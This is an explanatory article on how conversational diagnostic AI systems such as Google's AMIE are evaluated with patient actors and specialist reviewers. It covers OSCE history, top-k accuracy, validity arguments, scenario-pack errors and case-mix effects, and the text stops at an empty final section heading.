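# Evaluating conversational diagnostic agents with simulated patients and specialist reviewers

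## What is being tested and where the method comes from

A conversational diagnostic agent is an AI system that interviews a patient, usually by text chat. The patient describes a complaint, and the system asks questions until it has enough information to list conditions that could explain it and suggest next steps. One such system is AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), Google's research system for diagnostic dialogue. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians.

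The main way of testing conversational diagnostic systems comes from medical schools. Actors play patients from a script, the system and practising doctors each interview them, and specialist physicians rate the results. Nobody in the study is ill, so a bad answer harms nobody, and the researchers know the right diagnosis because they wrote it. But a clinic considering the system wants to know whether it is safe for real patients, and a good result with actors is only partial evidence of that. The strength of the evidence depends on how the researchers ran the study.

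### Why written questions are not enough

A medical licensing exam question includes all the information needed to answer it, such as the patient's age, symptoms and key blood result. Language models now get near-perfect marks on these exams. Patients, however, forget things, describe them vaguely, or don't know which of their symptoms is important.

*MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of simulated diagnostic conversations, gives an example of two conversations that start from the same complaint, a headache that has lasted about three weeks. The patient has giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness without treatment. In the first conversation, the system asks about scalp tenderness, jaw pain on chewing and changes in vision. The patient confirms all three, and the system makes the correct diagnosis. In the second, the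 system settles early on migraine or tension headache. It asks about stress, screen time, hydration and family history, but never about the scalp or jaw, and diagnoses a tension headache. It might well have made the correct diagnosis if the opening complaint had included those symptoms.

*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse language models diagnose when they have to find the facts for themselves. The study gave seven models 1,000 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each in two versions. In one, the model received the whole case. In the other, it received a single sentence (age, sex, reason for the visit) and had up to 50 turns to question a simulated patient or request examination findings and test results. Every model scored lower on the second version, by 25 to 37 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna ranked first on the complete cases, at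 83.9%, but fell to third, at 47.4%, when it had to ask for information.

The researchers then took the transcripts of the best interviewer, GLM 5.3 Flash, removed its diagnoses, and had the other models diagnose from those transcripts. The diagnostic accuracy of Llama 4 Scout, a weak interviewer, rose from 23.6% to 48.0% because it had better answers to work from, with the same medical knowledge. An earlier experiment, *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), shows a similar gap for its best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose first-choice diagnosis was right in 69% of cases with full information and 35% without.

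The exact size of the drop should be treated with caution. The simulated patient in the *Hx2Dx* experiment was itself a language model, instructed to answer only what the doctor asked. Ravenda and colleagues chose this design because a talkative patient would have revealed too much of the case, but real patients do volunteer information, sometimes including the crucial detail. The complete version also included every scan and biopsy that the original doctors had ordered, and some of those results strongly point to the diagnosis. The researchers have not yet tested larger reasoning models or models specialised for medicine. Still, all seven models' scores fell substantially and their ranking changed, so a high score on written cases is poor evidence that a system can conduct an interview.

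### The practical examination

The method comes from the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which medical schools developed long ago to assess students. Candidates move round a circuit of stations, often eight to twelve, and have a fixed time at each to complete a set task, such as taking a history or reaching a diagnosis. At many stations, a trained person plays a patient from a script, and all candidates face the same cases. An examiner watches and fills in a marksheet whose items the school chose beforehand.

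Simulated patients date from 1963, when the neurologist Howard Barrows, at the University of Southern California, coached an artist's model named Rose McWilliams to play "Patty Dugger", a paraplegic woman with multiple sclerosis. McWilliams was healthy, according to Penn Medicine's *Acting Sick*. Barrows had treated the real patient behind the role, and SIU School of Medicine's *Model Patients, Model Medical School* reports that McWilliams learned to reproduce the patient's abnormal reflexes, blind eye and worry. Barrows and Stephen Abrahamson described the idea in print in 1964 under the name "programmed patient". A history by the Association of Standardized Patient Educators (2014) quotes Barrows's definition, which requires coaching "so accurately that the simulation cannot be detected by a skilled clinician".

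The circuit of stations followed in 1975, when Ronald Harden and colleagues described it in the *British Medical Journal*. Their students spent five minutes at each station, and 16 stations made a convenient round. One script is for a 23-year-old nurse who has had asthma since childhood and was admitted to hospital the day before with sudden breathlessness. It gives her medical history, her smoking habits and the symptoms she does not have. At the next station, the students answered questions about what they had found out. Cases used to test AI systems today have much the same elements.

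The name is slightly younger than the method. *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins* (Gleeson, 2026) reports that Harden and colleagues called theirs an "objective structured examination" in 1975, which people then shortened to "structured exam". Gleeson says he coined the full name for a diploma dissertation in 1977. The first examination under that name took place in Dundee that June, with more than 100 assessments of final-year students in one morning, and the name reached print in 1979. Gleeson is describing his own role, but the dissertation's title page supports his claim to the name.

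Schools wanted the OSCE because the old format was unfair. The old format relied on an unstructured oral examination and the "long case". Rangiah (2026) explains in *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training* that examiners in the long case judged a candidate on a single patient. One student might get an easy patient and a kind examiner while another got neither. Examiners also concentrated on physical examination and largely left out history-taking, the skill that matters for evaluating a conversational agent. The OSCE gave everyone the same cases and divided the marking among several people. MSCAA's *Station 2*, training material for British examiners, states that more stations make the result more reliable.

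The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) had opponents from the start. It took a lot of preparation, and one examiner complained to Gleeson of "intellectual boredom" at having to tick checklists. The United States licensing examination has since dropped its version, which had 12 encounters of 15 minutes each.

Researchers who test AI systems keep the scripts, actors and marksheets but change much of the rest. In the first AMIE study, every consultation took place by text chat, without a physical examination, and the specialists rated it afterwards from the record. Researchers also use more cases, 159 in that study rather than a dozen or so, because they want to estimate how well one system performs across medicine. Later studies have used the design in new settings. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) reports a video version with 15 professional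 actors and 10 physicians, and *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) reports a version with 60 psychiatric scenarios in which psychiatrists played the patients.

### The basic terms

A *patient actor* is a person trained to play a patient from a script. Medical schools call this person a "standardised patient". The script is part of a *scenario pack*, the written case, which also contains the correct diagnosis and notes for the reviewers. The actor gets the script, the reviewers get the rest of the pack, and the system under test gets neither.

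The system's main product is a *differential diagnosis*, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's complaint. Researchers usually score it by *top-k accuracy*, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first *k* on the list:

top-k accuracy = (cases with the correct diagnosis at position *k* or higher) ÷ (all cases)

Take three invented cases.

| Correct diagnosis | The system's list, in order | Position |
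|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | appendicitis, gastroenteritis, ovarian cyst, urinary infection | 1 |
| Giant cell arteritis | tension headache, giant cell arteritis, migraine, sinusitis | 2 |
| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) | pneumonia, muscle strain, pleurisy, pulmonary embolism | 4 |

Top-1 accuracy is one in three (33%), top-3 accuracy is two in three (67%), and top-4 accuracy is 100%. Accuracy never falls as *k* increases, so "90% accurate" means very little without the value of *k*.

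Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as a match. Ravenda and colleagues graded a single final diagnosis per case and accepted answers that named the right kind of disease without the exact one. Under that rule, GLM 5.3 Flash was right in 54.4% of the conversations, compared with 36.6% under a strict rule.

Reviewers rate the *management plan*, which is the proposed tests, treatment, referral and follow-up, separately from the list of diagnoses because a system can rank the correct diagnosis first and still give unsafe advice. *Escalation* is advice to seek more urgent or in-person care, such as going to an emergency department today. In the second invented case, the system wrongly put tension headache first, but if it also sent the patient for urgent assessment, it may have saved her sight. A system that put giant cell arteritis first but suggested an appointment next month would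 have a better top-1 score, but the patient would have a worse outcome.

### From a score to a decision

Suppose a system averages 4.4 out of 5 for history-taking over 100 acted consultations, and a clinic proposes on that basis to let it interview patients before they see a doctor. In a 1990 essay, Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, set out a general method for working out what must be true for a score to support such a decision. *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* summarises the method in two steps: state the whole chain of inferences from the score to the decision, then check the evidence for each. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, apply it to simulation in medical training, where the chain has four inferences.

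The first is *scoring*, the claim that the score of 4.4 reflects what happened in the consultations. This claim fails if reviewers give high marks to long, courteous answers regardless of content, or if the scenario pack gives the wrong diagnosis.

The second is *generalisation*, the claim that another 100 cases of the same sort, with other raters, would give about the same number. A study with three chest-pain cases and one lenient reviewer can't support that claim.

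The next step is *extrapolation* from the test to real life. Patient actors may give clearer accounts than ill people do, and a system that does well with clear accounts may do poorly without them. Cook and Hatala point out that hardly anyone cares about performance in a simulation for its own sake; people use it as a proxy for something else.

The last link is the clinic's decision about whether to use the system this way. Even if the clinic could predict the system's behaviour perfectly, it would still have to consider who will catch the system's mistakes and what care the patients would otherwise get.

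Whether a study is valid depends on how its results are used. Cook and Hatala give the example of the PSA blood test, which is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because it leads to unnecessary biopsies and to treatment that often does not help, but it remains useful for monitoring patients after treatment. Similarly, results from a study with actors might justify a supervised trial in a clinic, like the one *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes for AMIE, but fall well short of justifying unsupervised use.

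The OSCE's long record with students does not settle the matter either. Cook and Hatala write that validity evidence strictly applies only to the purpose, context and group of people for which it was collected, and any evidence that examination scores predict later practice comes from human candidates. Language models can fail in ways that people writing marksheets for students had no reason to look for. One is confabulation, which means making a statement that is false or has no basis in the conversation. According to the supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, the AMIE researchers added a check for confabulation to rating items they had otherwise taken from established standards for doctors.

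Strength in one link of the validity argument can't make up for weakness in another. Even if three reviewers agree perfectly about a transcript, their agreement shows nothing about real patients. Cook and Hatala advise finding the most doubtful assumption first and putting the effort there. For a system that has only talked to actors, that is surely extrapolation, the assumption that its results will carry over to real patients.

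A study of this kind has roughly eight steps, and each of them supports or weakens one link more than the others:

1. Write the scenario packs. The choice of cases decides how far the result generalises.
2. Train the patient actors, on whose realism extrapolation depends.
3. Choose the comparison physicians and the medium, and arrange the blinding, which keeps actors and reviewers from knowing whether a person or a machine did the interview. A weak or handicapped comparison undermines the decision.
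4. Write the rating forms and the answer key, the part of the scenario pack that tells reviewers the correct diagnosis, acceptable alternatives and ideal plan (scoring).
5. Run the consultations, with the system and a physician each interviewing a patient actor for every case, and collect a differential diagnosis and a management plan from both (scoring again, since reviewers can rate only what the record contains).
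6. Have specialist reviewers, who took no part in the consultations, rate the transcripts and conclusions (also scoring).
7. Count the errors, above all the dangerous ones, and work out how many a sample of that size could have missed (the decision).
8. Compare the results with what happens when the system talks to real patients (extrapolation).

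## A complete example: AMIE against 20 primary care physicians

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Google's first AMIE study, appeared in *Nature* in April 2025 and followed almost all of these steps. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than those of the 20 primary care physicians (PCPs), and it got better ratings for almost everything else. The specialist reviewers found no difference in whether the advice about seeking further care was right or whether the record contained confabulations, two criteria that have more to do with safety than most of the others.

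### How Google trained AMIE

Google built this version of AMIE on PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model from 2023, and trained it further on medical exam questions, summaries of hospital notes and transcripts of about 89,000 real consultations. Real transcripts cover only some diseases and are full of slang and interruptions, so the researchers also used copies of AMIE to simulate consultations, a method called self-play. AMIE first wrote a patient's case from web searches. It then played the patient, the doctor and a moderator who decided when the conversation was over. A fourth copy, which had the correct diagnosis, criticised the doctor's questions and manner, and the doctor interviewed the same patient again from the beginning. After two rounds of criticism, the researchers used the improved conversations to train the next version of AMIE, which then generated new conversations in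 the same way. Each cycle produced 11,686 conversations about 5,230 medical conditions.

AMIE's self-play training closely resembled the test. The conversations were text chats of about 21 turns, roughly as long as those in the study, and ended with a diagnosis and a plan. The critic also looked for empathy and professionalism, which the reviewers later rated. The physicians had two pilot sessions to get used to the chat window and might have done better with proper training, as the researchers acknowledge.

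PaLM 2 is also out of date. A later version of AMIE uses Google's Gemini models, according to the medical website Omnicuris. The results below therefore come from a system that Google has since replaced, and a newer one could perform better or fail in different ways.

### From the cases to the ratings

Of the 159 scenario packs, 75 came from an examination laboratory attached to a medical school in India and 70 from one in Canada. The other 14 were samples from the website of a British examination for physicians. The researchers left out children, psychiatry, intensive care and hospital inpatients. Nearly all the patients had a disease to find, which is not true of people who visit a primary care clinic.

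Ten patient actors in each country played the parts. They were medical students, nurse practitioners and residents (doctors still in specialist training), and all had experience with OSCEs. The PCPs, also ten from each country, were board-certified and had a median of seven years' experience after residency.

Each simulated patient had two text-chat consultations of at most 20 minutes, one with AMIE and one with a PCP from the actor's country. This crossover design let the researchers compare AMIE and a physician on the same case, so neither side was disadvantaged by getting harder cases. The researchers randomised the order because an actor may tell the story better the second time. They did not tell the actors which consultation was which, and they instructed both AMIE and the physicians not to reveal whether they were human. According to the *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees'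 reports and the researchers' replies, they also delayed AMIE's messages so that actors could not identify it by its speed. Actors may well have identified it anyway by its long, tidy answers.

Before each reply, AMIE summarised what the patient had said, listed provisional diagnoses and noted what information was missing. It then drafted a message and checked it for errors and repetition.

After the consultation, AMIE or the physician filled in a form that asked for three to ten diagnoses in order of likelihood, and whether the patient needed a video or in-person consultation. It also asked for tests, treatments, a management plan and any follow-up. The actor filled in a different form covering 26 axes, such as politeness, listening and trustworthiness.

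The transcripts and forms then went to 33 specialist reviewers. Each case had three reviewers, matched by specialty and region, so Canadian lung specialists rated Canadian lung cases. Each reviewer had the answer key and rated both consultations for the case, in random order, on 32 axes. The researchers used the median of the three ratings, except when judging whether a diagnosis was correct, where they used the majority vote.

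The 159 patients had two consultations each, for a total of 318. Three specialists reviewed each consultation, which produced 954 reviews. However, the human side of the comparison rests on only 20 physicians, who carried out about eight consultations each on average.

### One patient with chest pain

The supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* prints both consultations for one case, a 45-year-old patient named Patricia Wilson. The answer key gives her probable diagnosis as angina (chest pain from reduced blood flow to the heart) or a type of heart attack that causes less obvious changes on a heart tracing. It lists gallbladder disease and indigestion as acceptable alternatives.

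Wilson told the physician that about two hours earlier, while walking home after lunch with her daughter, she had felt pain in the centre of her chest and discomfort in her upper stomach. In seven more messages, the physician asked about earlier episodes, other symptoms, her medical conditions, her risk factors for heart disease and what made the pain better or worse. Her answers strongly suggested a heart problem. The pain had lasted about 20 minutes, got worse with walking and eased with rest. She had felt sick, and her left arm had felt heavy. She had smoked ten cigarettes a day since she was 25, and her father had had a heart attack in his mid-fifties. The physician said the problem needed escalation and told her to go to the nearest emergency room if the pain came back.

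AMIE asked fewer questions, in three messages. It asked what the pain felt like, then about her age and medical history, then about family history, smoking and alcohol. The answers covered the pressure in her chest, the heaviness in her arm, the smoking and her father's heart attack. AMIE never asked whether walking had brought on the pain or whether she had felt sick. The actor did tell AMIE, but not the physician, that a doctor had found gallstones five years earlier. The physician had asked what medical conditions she had, and the actor had replied with her age and a vitamin she took. AMIE's question gave examples, including past surgery, and the actor answered it more fully.

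AMIE then explained that the cause might be angina or acid reflux. It urged her to get an in-person assessment immediately, with a heart tracing and blood tests, even though the pain had gone.

| Position | Physician's list | AMIE's list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acute coronary syndrome | Unstable angina |
| 2 | Acid reflux | Heart attack |
| 3 | Biliary colic (gallstone pain) | Stable angina |
| 4 | Pulmonary embolism | Acid reflux |
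| 5 | Pancreatitis | Atypical chest pain |
| 6 | | Costochondritis (inflamed rib cartilage) |
| 7 | | Peptic ulcer |
| 8 | | Gallbladder disease |
| 9 | | Panic attack or anxiety |
| 10 | | Pulmonary embolism |

Acute coronary syndrome is an umbrella term for unstable angina and heart attacks, so both lists have essentially the right answer in first place. Both also include the alternatives from the answer key. The two lists probably score the same on top-k accuracy for this case.

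The advice differs much more. A patient who may have had a heart attack two hours ago needs tests now, but in the last message the physician tells her to go to hospital only if the pain returns. Top-k accuracy does not measure that difference. It would be unfair to judge the physician on this message alone, because the physician also filled in a form about escalation and tests and may have asked for an in-person visit on it. The supplement does not print that form. The researchers also chose which of the 159 cases to publish.

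### Diagnostic accuracy

AMIE's lists were more accurate than the physicians' at every value of *k* from 1 to 10. The researchers plot the accuracies as curves without stating the percentages, but they give a P value for each gap. A P value is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if there were no real difference. The P value was 0.0017 for the first-choice diagnosis and 0.0003 or less for longer lists.

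The researchers calculated these values by bootstrapping. A computer drew 159 cases at random from the study's own 159, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap. It did this 10,000 times, and the spread of the results shows how much the gap depends on which cases happened to be in the study. The researchers then corrected for having tested ten values of *k*. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for AMIE's lead. But a low P value doesn't measure the size of the lead, which a clinic would need to work out how many more patients would get the right diagnosis.

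Reviewers rated how close each list came to the correct diagnosis on a five-level scale, from unrelated to an exact match. The main analysis accepted the top three levels, so a list could count as correct with only a closely related condition that might have helped to find the right one. AMIE's lead held when the researchers required an exact match, but it was no longer statistically significant when they accepted anything "somewhat related". One plausible reading is that the physicians usually had the right general area but named the precise disease less often than AMIE did.

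AMIE's lead could also have come from its longer lists. AMIE gave ten diagnoses, while the physicians gave 5.36 on average. If the correct diagnosis is seventh on AMIE's list, AMIE gets credit for it at *k* = 7, while a physician who listed five diagnoses gets credit only if one of those five is correct. One of the referees raised this, so the researchers cut AMIE's list in each case to the length of the physician's. The *Peer Review File* reports that this made little difference and that AMIE still led at every value of *k*. In the chest-pain case, for example, AMIE would lose its last five diagnoses and still have the right one in first place.

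The lead was uneven across specialties.

| Specialty | Cases | Was AMIE's lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory | 32 | Yes, at every *k* |
| Internal medicine | 16 | Yes, at every *k* |
| Neurology | 32 | Only for *k* above 5 |
| Cardiology | 31 | No |
| Gastroenterology | 33 | No |
| Obstetrics, gynaecology and urology | 15 | No; AMIE did not match the physicians |

These groups are small. In a group of 15 cases, one case changes the accuracy by almost 7 percentage points, so AMIE's weaker results in obstetrics, gynaecology and urology could easily be due to chance. The researchers say they did not design the study to compare specialties, and some specialties may have had harder cases. Even so, a maternity clinic could not rely on the overall result, because the strongest evidence for AMIE's lead comes from other kinds of patients.

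Ten of the cases described patients with no new disease, such as a sore throat or headaches from lack of sleep that had since resolved. AMIE again appeared to do better, but with so few cases the difference was not significant. Top-k accuracy is also a poor measure for these patients. The form required at least three conditions even for someone who was well, and a list can count as correct at *k* = 3 with two frightening diseases above the harmless explanation. Ten cases scored this way can't rule out that AMIE would alarm healthy people and send them for tests they don't need.

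### Ratings of the consultations

The specialists rated AMIE significantly higher than the physicians on 30 of 32 axes, and the patient actors on 25 of 26. For each axis, the researchers took the difference between AMIE's rating and the physician's in every case and tested whether the differences tended to favor AMIE or the physicians. They left out cases where a rater had marked the question as not applicable.

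Many of the thirty axes overlap, so they don't amount to thirty separate findings. On five of them, reviewers rate the doctor's explanations for accuracy, clarity, comprehensiveness, professionalism and structure. A reviewer who likes an explanation will probably rate it highly on all five. The length of AMIE's messages may also have helped its scores. AMIE wrote far more words than the physicians did, and the researchers suggest that long, well-organised replies may have given the impression of more time and care. They compare this with the finding that patients are more satisfied when doctors spend longer with them.

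The actors' ratings showed no significant difference between AMIE and the physicians in acknowledging mistakes. This question applied only when someone had made a mistake and it had come up in the conversation, which left 46 cases to compare.

The specialists' ratings of AMIE and the physicians did not differ significantly on two axes, the appropriateness of the escalation advice and the absence of confabulation. Both comparisons used all 159 cases. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* describes AMIE as "non-inferior" on these axes, which is more than the test can support. To show that one treatment is no worse than another, researchers normally set a limit beforehand on how much worse would still be acceptable, then show that the true difference is smaller. The paper's statistical methods describe no such limit. The researchers tested for a difference and did not find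 one, which could mean that AMIE and the physicians were equally good, or that errors were too rare for 159 cases to reveal a gap.

The escalation result also combines two very different errors. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024), the study's first version, uses a form that lets reviewers answer no either because the doctor failed to escalate when the patient needed it, which could have caused harm, or because the doctor escalated unnecessarily. The published comparison reduces these answers to yes or no. Suppose AMIE and the physicians each gave wrong advice in ten cases. AMIE would be much safer if its ten were needless referrals and the physicians' ten were missed emergencies, and much more dangerous if it were the other way round, but the yes-or-no result would be the same either way.

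### Where AMIE's advantage came from

A better diagnosis can come from a better interview or from better use of the same information. To separate these two causes, the researchers gave AMIE the transcript of the physician's interview with each patient and had it produce a list of diagnoses. AMIE had already produced one from its own interview with the same patient.

AMIE's lists were about equally accurate whether it worked from its own interviews or the physicians', and both sets were more accurate than the physicians' own lists. The researchers conclude that AMIE collected information about as well as the physicians and interpreted it better. The chest-pain case fits this, since the physician learned more about the pain than AMIE did.

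For this analysis, the researchers used an automatic grader, a language model that scores consultations, instead of specialists. The grader was Med-PaLM 2, another Google model built on PaLM 2. It judged, yes or no, whether each diagnosis on a list matched the correct one.

The grader agreed only moderately with the specialists (Cohen's kappa = 0.555). Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. If chance alone would produce agreement on 70% of diagnoses, for example, a kappa of 0.555 would mean agreement on 70% + (0.555 × 30%), or about 87%.

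Bias towards a related model matters little here because AMIE wrote both sets of lists, so a grader biased towards AMIE's style would raise both scores. The main comparison showed no sign of this bias either. When the grader replaced the specialists, AMIE's lead over the physicians was significant only for *k* above 3, whereas the specialists had found a lead from the first diagnosis on. Random errors by the grader are a bigger problem because they make a real difference between the two sets of transcripts harder to detect.

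The researchers also had AMIE diagnose from conversations cut short at various points. It could produce an accurate list of possible diagnoses from about the first ten turns, whether AMIE or a physician had done the interview. AMIE and the physicians drew out about the same number of words from the actors.

This result may be due as much to the actors as to the interviewers. The researchers acknowledge that the actors may have described their symptoms with more structure and clinical detail than many patients would. Wilson's first answer to AMIE included the pressure, the arm, the upper stomach and the 20 minutes, although AMIE had asked only what the pain felt like. When patients give so much in reply to one question, good and mediocre interviewers will get similar transcripts. Swapping transcripts made a large difference in the experiment by Ravenda and colleagues, whose simulated patient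 was less forthcoming.

The result gives little support to a clinic that wants a system to interview patients before they see a doctor. AMIE's advantage in this study was in diagnosis, which such a clinic would leave to the doctor. The study did not report the opposite swap, in which physicians would diagnose from AMIE's interviews, so it doesn't show whether those interviews would help a doctor.

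### What the referees changed

Tu and colleagues first released this work as a preprint in January 2024. They expanded the study before *Nature* published it, but the consultations were mostly the same in both versions.

| | Preprint, 2024 | *Nature*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 149 | 159 |
| Specialist reviewers | 23 | 33 |
| Reviewers per case | 1 | 3 |
| Specialist axes in AMIE's favour | 28 of 32 | 30 of 32 |
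| Actor axes in AMIE's favour | 24 of 26 | 25 of 26 |

One referee called the lack of information about the number and reliability of the reviewers "a major weakness". The researchers replied that a single specialist had rated each case, and they collected more ratings so that each case had three. In the preprint, the specialists' ratings showed no significant difference between AMIE and the physicians in follow-up advice or in avoiding inappropriate treatments. In the final version, AMIE did significantly better on both.

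The overall result was the same under the new ratings, but some details changed. In the preprint, AMIE matched or beat the physicians in every specialty. In the final version, it fell behind in obstetrics, gynaecology and urology. None of the ten new cases came from that group, so the new reviewers are the likely reason. AMIE's lead among the patients in India was not significant in the preprint but became significant in the final version. Some of the study's results evidently depend a good deal on who does the rating.

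The same referee objected mainly that the researchers had tested AMIE as if every patient were ill. The referee wrote that well over 80% of the work of assessing new symptoms in primary care is ruling disease out, and that people who used such a system at home might come to believe they were seriously ill. In response, the researchers added the ten cases without new disease and published a list of the correct diagnoses for all the cases. They declined to choose cases in proportion to how often generalists see them, which they said would need a far larger study. They also kept specialists as reviewers, although the referee thought generalists would be better judges of primary care.

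The other referee, Peter Szolovits, suggested asking the actors to guess whether they had talked to a person or a machine. The researchers considered this outside the study's aims and said they expected the actors would often have guessed correctly.

The referees' questions also led the researchers to report an unflattering result. To test AMIE with less cooperative patients, the researchers had a language model play all 159 patients in seven ways, and the automatic grader scored AMIE's diagnoses. Accuracy fell most when the patient spoke poor English. The researchers first gave this result only in their reply, and one referee made including it in the paper a condition of acceptance. The paper now says that AMIE was robust to many patient personalities but did worse with patients who had low English literacy. But the figures in the supplement show that AMIE's accuracy also fell significantly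 with patients who exaggerated or took offence easily, and that its first three diagnoses were less accurate with patients who were angry and rude. Only the worried and the talkative patients made no significant difference.

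## Writing the cases

A scenario pack determines what an interviewer can find out about the patient and which diagnosis counts as correct. If the pack contains a mistake, reviewers may mark a good answer as wrong. Even a set of packs with no mistakes can describe patients who are quite different from those a clinic sees.

### What a pack contains

Fourteen of the 159 cases in the first AMIE study are public. They match the samples in *PACES Station 2* (2015), from the Royal Colleges of Physicians of the United Kingdom, which show candidates what to expect in the practical examination for hospital physicians. The first sample is about Daniel Steele, a 63-year-old man coughing up blood. It has separate documents for the candidate, the actor and the examiners.

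The candidate gets a short letter from Steele's family doctor. It mentions the blood, some earlier chest infections and an X-ray that suggests bronchiectasis (permanently widened airways that collect mucus). The candidate then has 14 minutes to interview Steele.

The actor's script has two parts. Steele volunteers that he has been coughing up small amounts of blood for four weeks, and that his X-ray showed a lung condition whose name he has forgotten. He gives the rest only if asked. He has had a cough for two years, brings up phlegm every morning and gets breathless on hills. He had severe pneumonia as a child and has smoked 15 cigarettes a day since he was 17. The script also covers symptoms he doesn't have, such as weight loss, and details that probably don't matter, such as his dog and a short break in Paris. He is afraid of lung cancer and has four questions for the doctor. The case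 would hardly test interviewing if Steele told every candidate the whole story at the start.

The examiners get the answer key, which lists bronchiectasis as the probable diagnosis, with lung cancer and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease common in smokers, as alternatives. But the most pressing task in the key is to investigate for lung cancer, and top-1 accuracy would not measure whether the agent does so.

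A good script also includes some plausible wrong answers. In the eighth sample, Heba Kamel has been getting more breathless for 18 months. She smokes 20 cigarettes a day, cleans out her son's pigeon cages and has taken an antibiotic every night for ten years. Any of these could have damaged her lungs. The answer key lists the antibiotic as the cause. Kamel can't remember its name, and an interviewer who stops asking after learning that she smokes will miss it.

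### Making and checking a pack

In another part of the same examination, the doctor who hosts the event writes the cases on a standard template. According to MRCP(UK)'s *Guidelines Station 5 Scenarios*, the host may alter a patient's history so that a candidate can cover it in the time available. The host must then choose a patient who can deliver the altered history, and must rehearse it fully beforehand.

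According to the sample packs, the examiners should also rehearse the actor and agree on what a candidate must do to pass. They take rough notes during the consultation, partly to catch anything the actor says that is not in the script. Afterwards they can rate the case as easy, appropriate or difficult on MRCP(UK)'s *PACES23 Scenario Assessment Form*.

Some cases still contain mistakes. In the second sample, Anne Rogers is overweight and has abnormal liver tests. She drinks two large gins every evening and at least half a bottle of wine at weekends. The answer key gives her probable diagnosis as non-alcoholic fatty liver disease, with alcoholic liver disease as an alternative. Doctors normally reserve the first diagnosis for people who drink little, so a system that diagnosed alcoholic liver disease could be marked wrong despite having good grounds for its answer. The AMIE study also used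 non-alcoholic fatty liver disease as the correct answer.

The supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* contains a plainer error. It lists one patient, in the group without new disease, as having "Hypoglycemia from missing insulin intake". Hypoglycaemia is low blood sugar, but missing insulin raises blood sugar. Either the label or the case is wrong, and neither low nor high blood sugar would be harmless in someone who needs insulin. A simple safeguard is to give the complete script to two or three doctors who didn't write it. If they don't reach the diagnosis in the answer key, the case needs more work.

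Researchers who borrow examination cases also have to adapt them. Patricia Wilson, the AMIE patient with chest pain, is the thirteenth sample. In the examination she is already in hospital and has had a normal heart tracing, and a good candidate arranges blood tests and further tracings before she goes home. In the AMIE study she was typing to a doctor online, and neither of the printed conversations mentions an earlier tracing. The likely diagnosis is the same in both settings, but online the essential advice is to go to hospital, which the original answer key did not need.

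### Which patients the cases represent

Choosing cases is a form of sampling. Researchers who want to predict how a system will do in a clinic need cases that resemble the clinic's patients, just as pollsters try to question a group that resembles the electorate.

The AMIE researchers compared AMIE with family doctors using examination cases, which are a poor sample of primary care. In the British samples, another doctor has already seen the patients and decided that they need a hospital physician. *The PACES23 Examination*, from the Federation of the Royal Colleges of Physicians, describes the current version of the exam as a test for doctors completing at least their second year of internal medicine training. Examiners also like cases that separate strong candidates from weak ones. One of the 14 patients has Lambert–Eaton syndrome, a very rare cause of muscle weakness that a family doctor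 might never see.

Only 13 of the 159 patients (8%) were well. The researchers added ten of these cases specifically to include healthy patients. The list labels the other three as free of disease: two people who had too much coffee, one of whom also smoked too much, and a pregnant woman who wanted advice about flying. This is still far from one referee's description of primary care as mostly ruling out disease.

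The study left out psychiatry and paediatrics, where the interview is different because a parent may have to speak for a small child, or a suicidal patient may hide the most important fact. It was also not designed to examine patients with several illnesses at once. Some cases do include other conditions. Betty Drake, in the fourth British sample, has high blood pressure, COPD and newly discovered diabetes, but the interviewer is looking for a single explanation, pancreatic cancer. For an older patient who is breathless from both heart failure and COPD, the answer key would need both diagnoses and a plan that considers how treating one affects the other. Each AMIE patient also had only one visit. A later AMIE study, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, removed this limit with 100 multi-visit cases.

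### How the mix changes the result

Urgent cases show the effect of the mix most clearly. Suppose a system flags 95% of urgent patients and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. These figures are illustrative and don't describe AMIE. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients when half are urgent, as in a test full of serious diseases, and when 2% are.

| | Half are urgent | 2% are urgent |
|---|---|---|
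| Urgent patients | 500 | 20 |
| Correct alarms (95% of urgent patients) | 475 | 19 |
| Other patients | 500 | 980 |
| False alarms (20% of other patients) | 100 | 196 |
| All alarms | 575 | 215 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 83% | 9% |

In general, if *p* is the proportion of urgent patients:

share of alarms that are right = 0.95*p* ÷ (0.95*p* + 0.20 × (1 − *p*))

The system is the same in both columns, but the second has about ten false alarms for every real one, and the staff might soon start to ignore the alarms. A study that reported only that 83% of alarms were right would badly mislead a clinic where urgent cases are rare.

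It is better to include plenty of both urgent and non-urgent cases than to copy the clinic's mix. If 2% of patients are urgent, a set of 159 cases that copied the mix would include about three urgent ones, too few to measure how often the system misses one. Rare dangerous cases would require an even larger set. With plenty of both kinds, the two error rates can be reported separately, and each clinic can put its own value of *p* into the formula.

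This works only if the set has enough patients of each kind, and 13 well patients are not enough. Suppose a system raised false alarms for three of them, or 23%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 5% to 54%. In a clinic where 2% of patients are urgent and the system catches 95% of them, the share of alarms that are correct could be anywhere from about 3% to 28%.

The formula also assumes that the error rates stay the same in the clinic, which is doubtful because they depend on how clearly patients present as well as on how many are ill. No formula can give a result for children if the set contains no children.

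### Textbook stories and repeated diagnoses

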